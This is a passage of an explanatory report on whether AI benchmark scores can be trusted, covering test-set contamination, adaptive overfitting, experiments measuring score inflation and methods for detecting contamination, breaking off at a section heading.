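# Can benchmark scores of AI models be trusted when labs may have seen or optimised against the tests?

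## What a benchmark score claims and why exposure threatens it

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Developers run a model on it and publish the result, usually as a percentage, which readers use to compare the model with others. The practice took its modern form in the late 1980s. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), the US defence research agency DARPA wanted to know whether the research it funded was making progress, so it published data for building systems and tested those systems on other data that their builders had not seen.

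The best-known benchmarks today test language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. MMLU contains 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems, and HumanEval contains 164 Python programming problems.

### From question to percentage

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks and describes each as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it equals the reference answer. About 81% of these benchmarks use exact matching at least in part. Others give partial credit, or have people or a second language model grade the answers. In the simplest case, the score is the share of questions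 answered correctly.

Evaluators have more choice in how they test a model than a single score suggests. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) describes two ways of putting a multiple-choice question to a model. The evaluator can list all four options and prompt the model to pick one, as MMLU does. Or the evaluator can give only the question and count as the model's answer the option it rates as the most likely continuation.

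Tasks that involve writing and running code add many more such choices. The software, prompts and tools through which a model runs on a benchmark make up its harness, and labs often say little about theirs. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, looked at a week in which published scores put Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 at coding, with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 far behind. Marie did not take that ranking at face value, because the scores may not be comparable without the details of each setup.

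### Why public questions are hard to keep out of training

A language model learns in two broad stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, much of it from the web. In post-training, its developers train it further with examples and rewards.

Classical statistics calls for a held-out test, meaning questions that developers keep out of training and use only for evaluation. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that machine learning researchers put their tests on the internet instead of locking them away, and that popular ones draw millions of downloads. Anyone who crawls the web for training text may collect the test questions too. Bean and colleagues consider this likely even when developers act in good faith.

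Filtering benchmark questions out of training data is laborious. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes checking just 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks for identical stretches of text, near-duplicates and similarities of meaning. A web crawl is many orders of magnitude larger than that set of tasks, and a search for identical text will miss paraphrased or translated questions.

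### Three claims and their margin of error

Suppose a model scores 80% on a benchmark. A reader might conclude that it can solve about 80% of similar problems, that it is better than a rival that scored 74%, or that models are improving, because last year's best model scored 60%. These conclusions need different evidence, and a score can support one of them without supporting another.

The claim about level is the most demanding. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out the conditions for inferring a model's expected performance on new questions from its average on a particular set. The questions must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They must also be drawn independently from a single population of questions, and there must be enough of them.

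Even then, the score supports conclusions only about new questions of the same sort. Treating a score on grade-school word problems as a measure of "reasoning" requires a further argument for what researchers call construct validity, meaning that the test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly skip this step and report results as if scores and capabilities were the same thing. Bean and colleagues cite AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is poor evidence that a model can solve problems with harder arithmetic.

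Comparisons between models are more robust than individual scores. If every model's score is ten points too high, the ranking is still right. Koyejo writes in *Compass and certificate* that a benchmark can be "a bad thermometer and a good compass", but adds that its reliability for comparisons also has to be demonstrated. Exposure, meaning any contact between a benchmark and a model's development, distorts a ranking when one model has had more of it than another. It undermines the claim of progress when newer models have had more exposure than older ones, which is a real possibility because a public test has more time to spread each year.

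Before any of this, there is plain chance. A benchmark contains only some of the questions that its makers might have written, and a different selection would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical size of that chance error. For questions marked simply right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of right answers and n the number of questions. For a score of 80% on 500 questions, that is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 0.018, which is 1.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% interval, which here runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%.

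Suppose a rival model scores 83% on a test of the same size. The difference between the two scores has a larger standard error than either score alone, because both contain chance error. If the two results are independent, the margin of error on the difference is about ±4.8 points, so a 3-point lead could easily be luck. If both models answered the same questions, an analyst can reduce that margin by comparing them question by question, since questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the margin shrinks to about ±3.4 points, which is still larger than the 3-point lead.

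Miller calculates that, on reasonable assumptions, a benchmark needs about 1,000 questions to detect a true 3-point difference four times out of five. Scores are less precise when questions are related. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage, and the standard error tripled when Miller accounted for this.

Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such tests, examined one public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

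Adding more questions reduces chance error but doesn't remove the error caused by exposure. Suppose a model can answer 70% of a benchmark's questions unaided and has also memorised the answers to a random third of them. It gets all of that third right and 70% of the rest, for a total of 80%. On 500 questions the 95% interval is the one above, 76.5% to 83.5%, and the true figure of 70% lies well outside it. On a test the size of MMLU the standard error would fall to about 0.3 points, so the interval would be narrower but still centred on 80%.

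### Four students with the same mark

Memorised answers are only one form of exposure. Four students could all report 80% on the same exam even though one had seen the questions beforehand, one had sat the exam twenty times and reported the best mark, one had drilled past papers, and one had learned the subject.

Seeing the questions corresponds to contamination: the presence in a model's training data of a benchmark's questions, answers or close variants of them.

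Sitting the exam twenty times corresponds to adaptive overfitting, where a score is inflated because earlier scores on the same test guided the choice of model. A lab can do this without any test questions in its training data, by building many versions of a model, scoring them all on the same benchmark and releasing the one that did best. Some of that version's lead will be luck, just as the best of twenty marks is above the student's average even if the student learned nothing between sittings. The same thing can happen more slowly in public through a release feedback loop, in which a lab publishes a model, sees its scores and uses them to shape the next one.

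Benchmark-specific training, like drilling past exam papers, uses material that resembles a benchmark's tasks without containing its questions. It is the hardest case to judge. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who call it training on the test task, consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable, rather than malpractice. A student who drills past papers probably learns some of the subject too. Hardt, writing for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a choice between a worse student who came better prepared and a better student who prepared less. Anyone who prefers the better student has to adjust the marks for preparation, though an employer whose work looks just like the exam might accept the marks as they are.

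A new exam in the same format would help to tell the students apart. The student who had seen the paper would do worse on it, and so, most likely, would the one who had reported the best of twenty marks. The student who had drilled past papers would do worse only if the format changed too. Real models are harder to sort, because one model can have done all four to some extent.

Exposure is also easy to confuse with other faults that make a score uninformative, such as wrong reference answers. If 5% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong, a model that gets everything right will score about 95%, and keeping the questions secret won't fix that. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) lists both wrong reference answers and contamination among the problems with SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that OpenAI retired in February 2026.

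A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that the best models score so similarly near the top that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found saturation in nearly half of 60 benchmarks. Exposure may hasten saturation, but it can also happen because models have learned to do the task.

### The argument for distrust

The case against taking published scores at face value has four premises: labs gain from high scores, they can be exposed to the test, exposure raises scores more than it raises ability, and outsiders cannot tell by how much. If all four are true, someone looking at a high score does not know how much of it is due to ability.

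The claim that labs gain from high scores is the easiest to support. Ganhotra notes that labs promote new models with coding scores and that companies use the same scores to choose tools. Hardt's essay describes chief executives reciting their MMLU results to shareholders. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025), a review of about 100 studies, reports misaligned incentives and gaming of results under commercial pressure to post the best score. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) writes that raising scores is expensive, but that the field has a much clearer idea of how to do that than of how to make meaningful benchmarks.

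The general form of this worry is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces it from economist Charles Goodhart's remark about monetary policy, through Keith Hoskin's reformulation, to Marilyn Strathern, who made it popular. Taken literally, the adage is too strong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends on the discrepancy between the measure and the true goal, especially on how often that discrepancy is very large. Where extreme discrepancies are common enough, picking the highest scores mostly picks the largest discrepancies. Pushing the measure further then either does nothing for the goal (the weak form of the law) or harms it (the strong form). The adage is therefore a reason to check a benchmark rather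 than assume it has failed.

All of this can happen even when labs are honest. Web crawls pick up test questions by accident. Bean and colleagues note that when a whole field works to improve on one benchmark, it keeps the methods that suit that benchmark.

A lab can see the questions in a public benchmark and optimise against them. It has less opportunity to do this with a private test, whose questions are not published, though it can still use any scores it gets back to guide its work.

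The argument depends mostly on the claim that exposure raises scores more than it raises ability. Drilling may raise both, but by different amounts, so the size of the gap matters. An inflation of one point would fall within the standard error of most benchmarks, while an inflation of ten points would reorder many leaderboards.

Outsiders usually cannot inspect the training data, because the developers of most recent models do not publish it. They can still write new questions or look for signs of memorisation in a model's answers, though only evidence can show how much they learn that way. The next sections test these premises, starting with how test questions get into training data and how much they change a score.

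## Test questions in the training data: routes and effect on scores

*A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) starts from a narrow definition of contamination, in which the training and test sets share at least one item. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a broad definition, which counts any leaked information that signals the right answer to even one test question. The working definition, which also counts close variants, is between the two.

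All of these definitions describe what is in the training data, not how it affects the score. Cheng and colleagues note that some researchers would rather reserve the word "contamination" for overlap that raises performance. Under that definition, nobody could establish contamination by looking at the data alone, so it is simpler to ask separately whether a question was in the data and how it affected the score. Several experiments below found that a test question can be in the training data without affecting the score.

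### What leaks

Contamination is worst when the training data contains a question together with its answer. A question alone helps much less, since the model only becomes familiar with the wording.

Training on rephrased test questions is closer to training on the exact questions than it may seem. The test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, asks how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11. Its training set asks how many positive three-digit numbers are divisible by 11. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found 79 cases like this, or 1.6% of the test set. A developer who used only the training set would therefore still have exposed the model to rephrased test questions. Translated test material can also raise scores, even when the translation is between programming languages. When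 Yang and colleagues trained a coding model on HumanEval solutions rewritten in C, its score on the original Python problems rose from 36% to 48%.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, extend the idea further. They call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. In one of their examples, the test item, from a benchmark of short Python exercises called MBPP, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The matching training item does the same task with a different method and different variable names.

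Finally, test content can reach the training data through side material, such as a blog post that works through a test problem or the article on which a reading question is based. The line between contamination and legitimate training is hard to draw here, because models also learn facts by reading articles. Yang and colleagues leave open another borderline case, in which two word problems have the same structure but different names and numbers. Training on such problems is already close to drilling past exam papers.

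### How it gets there

Web crawls are the most obvious route, because benchmark files are in public code repositories and people discuss the questions in teaching materials and solution write-ups. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, ran web searches for 513 MMLU questions and found the right answer among the results for about a quarter of them. For 13.8%, the results also contained a good part of the question's wording. This doesn't prove any particular model trained on those pages, and a short answer can turn up by coincidence.

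Test questions also enter training data through other datasets. Yang and colleagues found in 2023 that MathInstruct, a training collection that draws on MATH, contained rephrasings of 769 of the 5,000 MATH test problems. They also found rephrasings of between 8.5% and 18.9% of HumanEval's 164 problems in samples from three large collections of code and web text.

Some of this text comes from other models. CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises written by an OpenAI model, contains reworded versions of 21 HumanEval problems. A model trained on test questions can reproduce them when asked for exercises, even if nobody intended to copy a benchmark. Some matches could also be coincidental. One of the 21 problems asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n, which could come from any introductory textbook.

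Post-training datasets are smaller and more carefully chosen, but they can contain test questions too. The developers of the model Olmo 3 publish its training data, including the part used for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model earns rewards for good answers. In that part, Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The developers had reported a ZebraLogic score for the model, and they have since fixed the error. The score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues attribute this gain largely to the copies. It had risen by more, from 18% to 28.4%, in the stage before, where they found no copies. They also point out that outsiders could find the mistake only because the data was open, so it isn't evidence that Olmo 3 is worse than its closed rivals.

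Even evaluating a model can leak test questions into training data, because typing them into a commercial chatbot gives them to a company that may later train on its users' conversations.

Developers try to filter benchmarks out of training data, mostly by searching for matching stretches of text. Spiesberger and colleagues tested several published filters on semantic duplicates they had already confirmed, and the best one removed 6.5% of them. In the parts of the Olmo 3 data they searched, every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems in a harder set from the programming contest site Codeforces. The MBPP result is unsurprising because many people have written code for tasks like those in the benchmark, such as flattening a list.

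### How far a leak can push a score

In an extreme case, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 13B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, on rephrased test questions. Its MMLU score rose from 54.8% to 85.9%, and its GSM8K score from 28.7% to 95.3%. A related coding model reached 81.1% on HumanEval, where GPT-4 scored 67%. But they trained the MMLU model on the rephrased test 16 times, and on nothing else in that phase, which is far more exposure than a few stray pages in a web crawl would give.

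In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of smaller doses of test data by training models from scratch with between 0 and 3,162 copies of a test in the training data. The test was MATH, whose 5,000 test problems and worked solutions come to about 1.4 million tokens (the words and word fragments that models process). The models came in five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), all tiny by current standards.

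Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and copies of the test replaced ordinary web text so that the total stayed the same. The largest model trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, of which one copy of the test made up 0.02%, 100 copies made up 2%, and 3,162 copies made up nearly two thirds. The smallest model trained on only 680 million tokens, so 100 copies made up a fifth of its data.

The models had to write out solutions, and the score was the share of problems with a correct final answer. Up to about 10 copies, scores stayed near the baseline, which is close to zero for models this small. At around 100 copies, they jumped to near the maximum.

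Schaeffer and colleagues then tested the models on two altered versions of the questions. One reworded the problems but kept the numbers, and the other kept the wording but changed the numbers and therefore the answers. Scores on both fell to at most 0.04%, or two problems in 5,000, however many copies of the test the training data had contained. The models had memorised solutions without learning any usable mathematics. This is strong evidence that contamination can raise a score without raising ability, though such small models had almost no ability to build on. A larger model might be able to adapt a solution it had memorised.

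#### One copy and the scaling law

A count of right answers can miss smaller changes, so Schaeffer and colleagues also measured the loss on the reference solutions, which is lower the more probable a model finds each successive token. They fitted a scaling law, a curve that relates loss to the amount of computation spent on training:

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

C is the computation and R is the number of copies. As C grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so E(R) is the loss that the model would approach with unlimited computation. Without contamination, E(R) was 3.594, which means that the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 3%. With 316 copies, E(R) was 0.0347, which means a typical probability of about 97%.

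With a single copy of the test in the training data, almost all the models had a lower loss than the estimated floor for models trained on clean data. Taken literally, this means one copy reduced loss more than any amount of extra computation on clean data could. But the floor is extrapolated from five small models trained on one kind of web text, and a lower loss does not necessarily mean a higher score, since the models trained with one copy still got almost no problems right.

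#### Why long answers are harder to recite

To recite a solution, a model must get every token right. If it has a 99% chance of producing each correct token, it will reproduce 100 tokens without error about 37% of the time and 400 tokens about 2% of the time. Errors become more likely at a higher temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token. When Schaeffer and colleagues raised the temperature to 1, the scores of heavily contaminated models fell by a factor of up to 40, while the scores of models with 10 or fewer copies of the test in their training data roughly halved. The largest model with 316 copies lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it at 400.

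A second formula describes the process, giving the loss on the token at position t as about E + A · t^(−α). If E is well above zero, the chance of completing a solution shrinks exponentially with its length. If E is close to zero, the outcome depends on α. When α is 1 or below, the chance still approaches zero as solutions get longer. When α is above 1, the model becomes more certain faster than errors can accumulate, so its chance of reciting even a very long solution levels off above zero.

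Multiple-choice questions demand far less recitation, because a slight preference for the right option is enough to earn the mark. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, mixed questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into the training data and kept 10,000 others out for comparison. A model with 774 million parameters scored 49% on the questions it had never seen, 65% on those it had seen four times and 96% on those it had seen 144 times. Even the smallest model, at 124 million parameters, gained about six points from four repetitions, whereas 10 copies of MATH had barely raised the scores of models of similar size.

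### Dilution and forgetting

The effect of test questions in the training data depends on both the number of copies and how much other text the model reads. Bordt and colleagues repeated questions 12 times in the training data of a 124-million-parameter model. When the model trained on twice the standard 20 tokens per parameter, it scored 18 points higher on those questions than on unseen ones. At 15 times the standard amount, they could no longer measure a difference.

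The timing of contamination also matters. Another run had all the contamination in one early stretch of training, followed by fresh text. After five times the standard amount of fresh text, even questions repeated 144 times gave no measurable advantage. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated this experiment and also found a great deal of forgetting, but the effect at 144 repetitions was still statistically significant. The paper raises the possibility that the groups of questions differed systematically, which could look like an effect of contamination.

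The pattern holds in somewhat larger models. Bordt and colleagues took OLMo-7B, a partly trained model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it on benchmark questions four times, which raised its score by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had gone. For *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The models memorised a given text less well when it made up a smaller share of the training data, and the 1-billion-parameter models could forget text that appeared only early in training.

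Schaeffer and colleagues also saw dilution with MATH. Training on fresh web text lowered the loss of clean models but raised the loss of heavily contaminated ones, because it displaced what they had memorised. Further training on the official MATH training set helped models trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test and harmed those trained on more. A drop in test score after relevant training may therefore be a sign that a model is losing memorised answers.

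Since labs now train on much more text than the standard amount, a few copies of a test in an early part of a web crawl may have little effect on the final score. This doesn't apply to test questions leaked in post-training, because it comes last and the model sees little new text afterwards that could reduce their effect.

Spiesberger and colleagues tested the effect of a leak in post-training data by replacing 500 of 10,000 examples with reworded questions from a reasoning benchmark called MuSR, four versions for each of 125 questions. Three models trained on this data, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, scored 13 to 17 points higher on those questions than models trained only on clean examples. They also scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 MuSR questions, which had no duplicates in the data. The models had evidently learned something about how MuSR questions work as well as particular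 answers.

Spiesberger and colleagues consider this dose realistic because they found duplicates of individual MBPP problems at about that rate in the Olmo 3 data. But they applied it to half of a benchmark at once, so duplicates made up 5% of the training set, and they trained on that set ten times. Part of the Olmo model's gain also came from the clean model getting worse during training. The result shows that a modest leak late in training can affect scores, but it is weaker evidence of how much the leaks in real post-training sets affect them.

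### LeakScale: the same task with and without the leak

Comparing scores on leaked and unleaked questions can mislead because the leaked ones may be easier. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) avoids this problem by giving every task both to a model that has seen the answer and to one that hasn't.

The experiment uses 2,048 newly made tasks, half of them SQL database queries and half small Python functions. Each task leaves one value open and offers four candidates. For example, a Python function might keep only the records above a threshold, which could be 3, 5, 7 or 9. Each task has a unique code, and a private list assigns one of the four values to that code. Nothing in the task indicates which value is correct, so someone who has not seen the list can only guess and will be right a quarter of the time.

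Singh then splits the tasks into two halves and trains two adapters for each model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves while the original weights stay fixed. Adapter A learns the assigned values for the first half of the tasks and adapter B those for the second half. For every task, one adapter has seen the answer and the other hasn't, and both have had the same amount of training. The effect of exposure is the average difference between them:

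τ = (1/N) · Σ (Y_exposed − Y_unexposed)

N is the number of tasks, and the two Ys are the shares of correct answers on one task, each from 16 attempts. Both shares in each difference come from the same task, so variation in difficulty between tasks cannot distort it.

Singh ran this with two open models, Mistral 7B and the larger Gemma 4 31B. He also tested two altered versions of every task, one with new wording and one with new names for the tables and data fields. Accuracies in the table are percentages, and effects are percentage points.

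| Model and task type | Accuracy, unexposed | Accuracy, exposed | Effect | Effect, reworded | Effect, renamed fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83 | 28.05 | +3.22 | +3.21 | +3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65 | 31.85 | +7.20 | +7.50 | +2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01 | 35.67 | +10.66 | +10.31 | +5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98 | 29.24 | +4.26 | +4.09 | +4.51 |

All twelve effects are clearly above zero, but their size depends on settings Singh chose. Each answer appeared 32 times in each of two formats, and he ran the adapters at between 28% and 44% of a nominal full strength. He also trained only one adapter for each combination of model, task type and half, so the results don't show how much the effects would vary between training runs.

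### Why rewording broke one effect and not the other

In the MATH experiment, the benefit of contamination disappeared when the wording changed, but in Singh's experiment almost all of it remained. The two results are compatible because the models had learned different kinds of things.

The small MATH models had memorised long strings of text, which they could reproduce only when given a problem's exact wording, and they had no other way to reach the answer. Singh's models had learned a link between a code and a value. That link still works when the task is reworded, because the code, the four candidates and the right answer stay the same. Changing the numbers in the MATH problems was a harsher test than rewording them, since even a perfectly recalled answer would then be wrong.

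The models also differed in ability. Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B could already recognise a reworded task as the same one, and Yang and colleagues' Llama models carried answers over from rephrased questions to the originals. No experiment has varied the kind of knowledge and the size of the model separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes. A real benchmark may contain both sorts of question. Recalling which option is right on MMLU is more like Singh's task, and reproducing a page of algebra is more like the MATH task.

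If a model's score falls sharply when the test questions are reworded without being made harder, that suggests it memorised the original wording. A steady score is weaker evidence that the model did not train on the questions, because it can still use a memorised fact when the wording changes.

### No standard discount

None of these results gives a fixed number of points to subtract from a suspect score. Singh's tasks are deliberately impossible without the leak, so exposure has plenty of room to help. In the case with the largest effect, the rise from 25% to 36% is what we would expect if the model recalled about 14% of the answers and guessed the rest. Suppose another model can solve 80% of a benchmark unaided and recalls the answers to a random 14% of the questions. It would have got most of those right anyway, so its score rises by less than 3 points.

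The effect on the score also depends on which questions leak. Suppose a model would get 70 of a test's 100 questions right unaided, but memorises the answers to 30 of them. If those 30 are a random selection, its score rises to about 79. If they are all questions it could already answer, the score stays at 70, and if they are the 30 it couldn't, it scores 100. In that last case, removing the leaked questions doesn't correct the score, because the model gets all the remaining 70 right.

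Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, compared pairs of models trained identically except that one in each pair had also seen test questions. They found that dropping memorised questions corrects the score when questions leak at random, but not when harder questions are more likely to leak. In that case, an analyst also has to estimate what the model would have answered without the leak.

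They propose that developers deliberately insert some test questions into the training data, at random and at known rates. Developers can then use the model's behaviour on those questions, which it has certainly seen, to estimate how likely it is to have memorised each of the others. Ten inserted examples were enough to calibrate a simple estimate, but predicting the answers the model would otherwise have given took much more data. Only the lab that trains the model can do any of this.

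### The largest models

Outsiders do not know how much test material was in the training data of the leading commercial models or how much it affected their scores, though some companies have published their own estimates. According to Bordt and colleagues, OpenAI concluded that contamination made very little difference to GPT-4's results, while Meta estimated that it raised Llama 3's scores by up to 8 points on one common-sense benchmark and 14 on another. Both companies searched for matching text, a method that misses most rephrased questions.

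Larger models gain more from each copy of a test question, but they also train on far more text, which dilutes the effect. When Bordt and colleagues trained models on the same 7 billion tokens, including test questions four times raised scores by 5 points in a model with 124 million parameters and by 20 points in one with 1.6 billion. They infer from the published training settings of Llama 3 405B, one of the largest open models, that it has forgotten the data it saw at the start of training. This inference rests on a calculation of how fast the effect of old training fades, and nobody has checked it by planting test questions in the training data of a model that size.

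A strong model has fewer wrong answers for a leak to correct, but it may be better at applying a leaked solution to a new question. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from models of up to 344 million parameters how these two effects would combine.

Developers also increasingly use models to rewrite existing text in bulk for training data, which can turn one test question in that text into many reworded copies. Spiesberger and colleagues expect closed training sets to contain more of these duplicates than the Olmo 3 data does, but they had no way to count them.

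## Detecting contamination from outside and inside a lab

A lab can search its training data to check whether its model trained on a benchmark. Outsiders usually have to infer this from the model's behaviour. How well they can do that depends on whether they can see the probabilities the model gives to each token or only its answers.

### Searching the training data

The usual search looks for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, use runs of 13 and calculate

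η = (13-grams in the text that also occur in the training data) / (all 13-grams in the text)

They treat a text as unseen only if η is below 20%. An earlier test collection allowed up to 80%, so most of an "unseen" text could be material the model had trained on.

Slight rephrasing is enough to defeat this search. A 40-word question contains 28 runs of 13 consecutive words, and replacing the 13th, 26th and 39th words breaks every run. The overlap falls from 100% to zero, although 37 of the 40 words are unchanged. Shorter runs would catch more rewritten questions, but they would also match more stock phrases.

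The search can also raise false alarms. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of SQuAD, a reading test built on Wikipedia passages. Any training set that includes Wikipedia will overlap heavily with SQuAD, even if none of the questions leaked.

### Min-K% Prob

An auditor who lacks the training data can try membership inference, which estimates from a model's behaviour whether that data included a given text. Most of these methods need the probability the model gives to each token of the text. Anyone can calculate these probabilities for a model with downloadable weights, but companies that offer their models only as an online service reveal few or none of them.

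The simplest method measures how probable the whole text is to the model, but some texts are easy to predict even if the model has never seen them. Min-K% Prob therefore averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable k% of tokens. With k at 20, that means the 10 least likely tokens of a 50-token question. An unseen text will probably contain a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, so a high average suggests that the model has seen the text.

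Researchers usually report the accuracy of these methods as an AUC, the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) cites AUCs of 0.70 to 0.84 for Min-K% on Meta's LLaMA models. But many early trials compared old training texts with newly published ones, such as Wikipedia pages from before 2017 and after 2023. A method can tell those apart by their dates and topics without detecting whether the model was trained on them.

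Shi and colleagues matched the two groups on vocabulary and, where they could, on date and quality. On the matched groups, Min-K% averaged an AUC of 0.66, and the best of 18 methods reached 0.68. Curated maths problems, including those from GSM8K, were much easier to detect than other text, which is mildly encouraging for benchmark audits. When they deliberately mismatched the groups, AUCs changed by up to 0.42.

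A 2026 competition had a similar outcome. Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report*, asked entrants to work out which code files a model had trained on, and removed files that simple word counts could classify. The winning method reached an AUC of 0.773 on one model and 0.753 on another that entrants could not practise on. The other methods, including Min-K%, scored between 0.56 and 0.61. The winning method gave more weight to comments and unusual names than to routine code, and also used the model's internal activations, which are available only to someone with the weights.

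### The question-order test

Oren and colleagues found a way to detect contamination without comparison texts. The questions in a benchmark file are often in an arbitrary order that is the same in every copy. A model trained on the file may have learned that order, and would then assign it a higher probability than a shuffled one. There is no reason for a model that has never seen the file to favour the published order.

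Take a benchmark of four questions, which can stand in 24 orders. The auditor joins the questions into one text in each order and records the log-probability that the model gives to each text. The p-value is

p = (number of other orders that score higher + 1) / (number of other orders + 1)

Suppose the published order scores −410 and the other 23 orders score between −431 and −412. None of the others scores higher, so p = 1/24, about 0.04. If seven of them had scored higher, p would be 8/24, about 0.33, which is unremarkable.

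Every model will assign the highest probability to one of the 24 orders. But if the publisher shuffled the questions and the model was never trained on the file, there is only a 1 in 24 chance that this is the published order. An auditor who flags a model only when p is below 0.05 will therefore wrongly flag a clean model at most 5% of the time, a guarantee that few other detection methods offer.

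A real benchmark has too many possible question orders to try them all, so the auditor samples some at random. With 99 shuffles, p cannot fall below 0.01. To get smaller values, Oren and colleagues split the file into blocks of neighbouring questions. In each block, they take the log-probability of the published order and subtract the average for shuffled orders. Suppose five blocks give differences of 2, 1, 3, 0 and 2. The average is 1.6, with a standard error of about 0.5. A t-test checks whether this average is further above zero than chance would explain, and gives p ≈ 0.017. The guarantee for this version is approximate.

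Oren and colleagues tried the method, with 50 blocks, on a 1.4-billion-parameter model that they had trained on known numbers of copies of ten test sets. With 10 or more copies, the p-values were practically zero. For the three test sets included only once, the p-values were between 0.16 and 0.48, so the test missed all three. Detection became reliable at around four copies.

They then tested five public models on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The clearest case was Mistral 7B on a set of school science questions, with p = 0.001, which is borderline given the number of tests. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) later applied the method to multilingual benchmarks and flagged several at the 0.001 level for 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma.

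These results hold only if the published order was arbitrary. Oren and colleagues had to drop 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files because the test flagged models that could not have trained on them. If a file is sorted by topic or contains near-duplicates, a model can assign a higher probability to the published order without having seen the file. The test also detects only copies that keep that order, so it would miss questions that were scattered across web pages, reworded or shuffled before training.

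### CoDeC: do examples help or hurt?

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, propose a method called CoDeC that does not depend on order. It relies on the fact that a few examples normally help a model with unfamiliar material by showing the format and vocabulary. If the model has memorised the material, the examples add little and can disrupt its recall.

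The auditor first measures the average log-probability of a question's tokens with nothing in front of it. The auditor then puts another question from the same benchmark in front and measures again. After repeating this for every question, the auditor calculates

S = (number of questions on which confidence fell) / (number of questions)

If confidence fell on 170 of 200 questions, the score is 85%. A score above 80% is usually read as strong contamination, one below 60% as no contamination, and anything in between as inconclusive.

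In trials on models with known training data, CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K%. These AUCs are for whole datasets, so they can't be compared with the ones above for single texts. The unseen datasets were also newer than the training data, the same weakness that inflated early results for Min-K%.

CoDeC can detect reworded questions, which n-gram searches miss. When Zawalski and colleagues trained a model on altered or cropped MMLU questions, its CoDeC score on the original MMLU still rose sharply. But training on some MMLU questions also raised the CoDeC score on others the model had never seen. The researchers accept that a high score does not prove a dataset was in the training data. In this report's terms, CoDeC cannot reliably distinguish contamination from benchmark-specific training.

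### When only the answers are available

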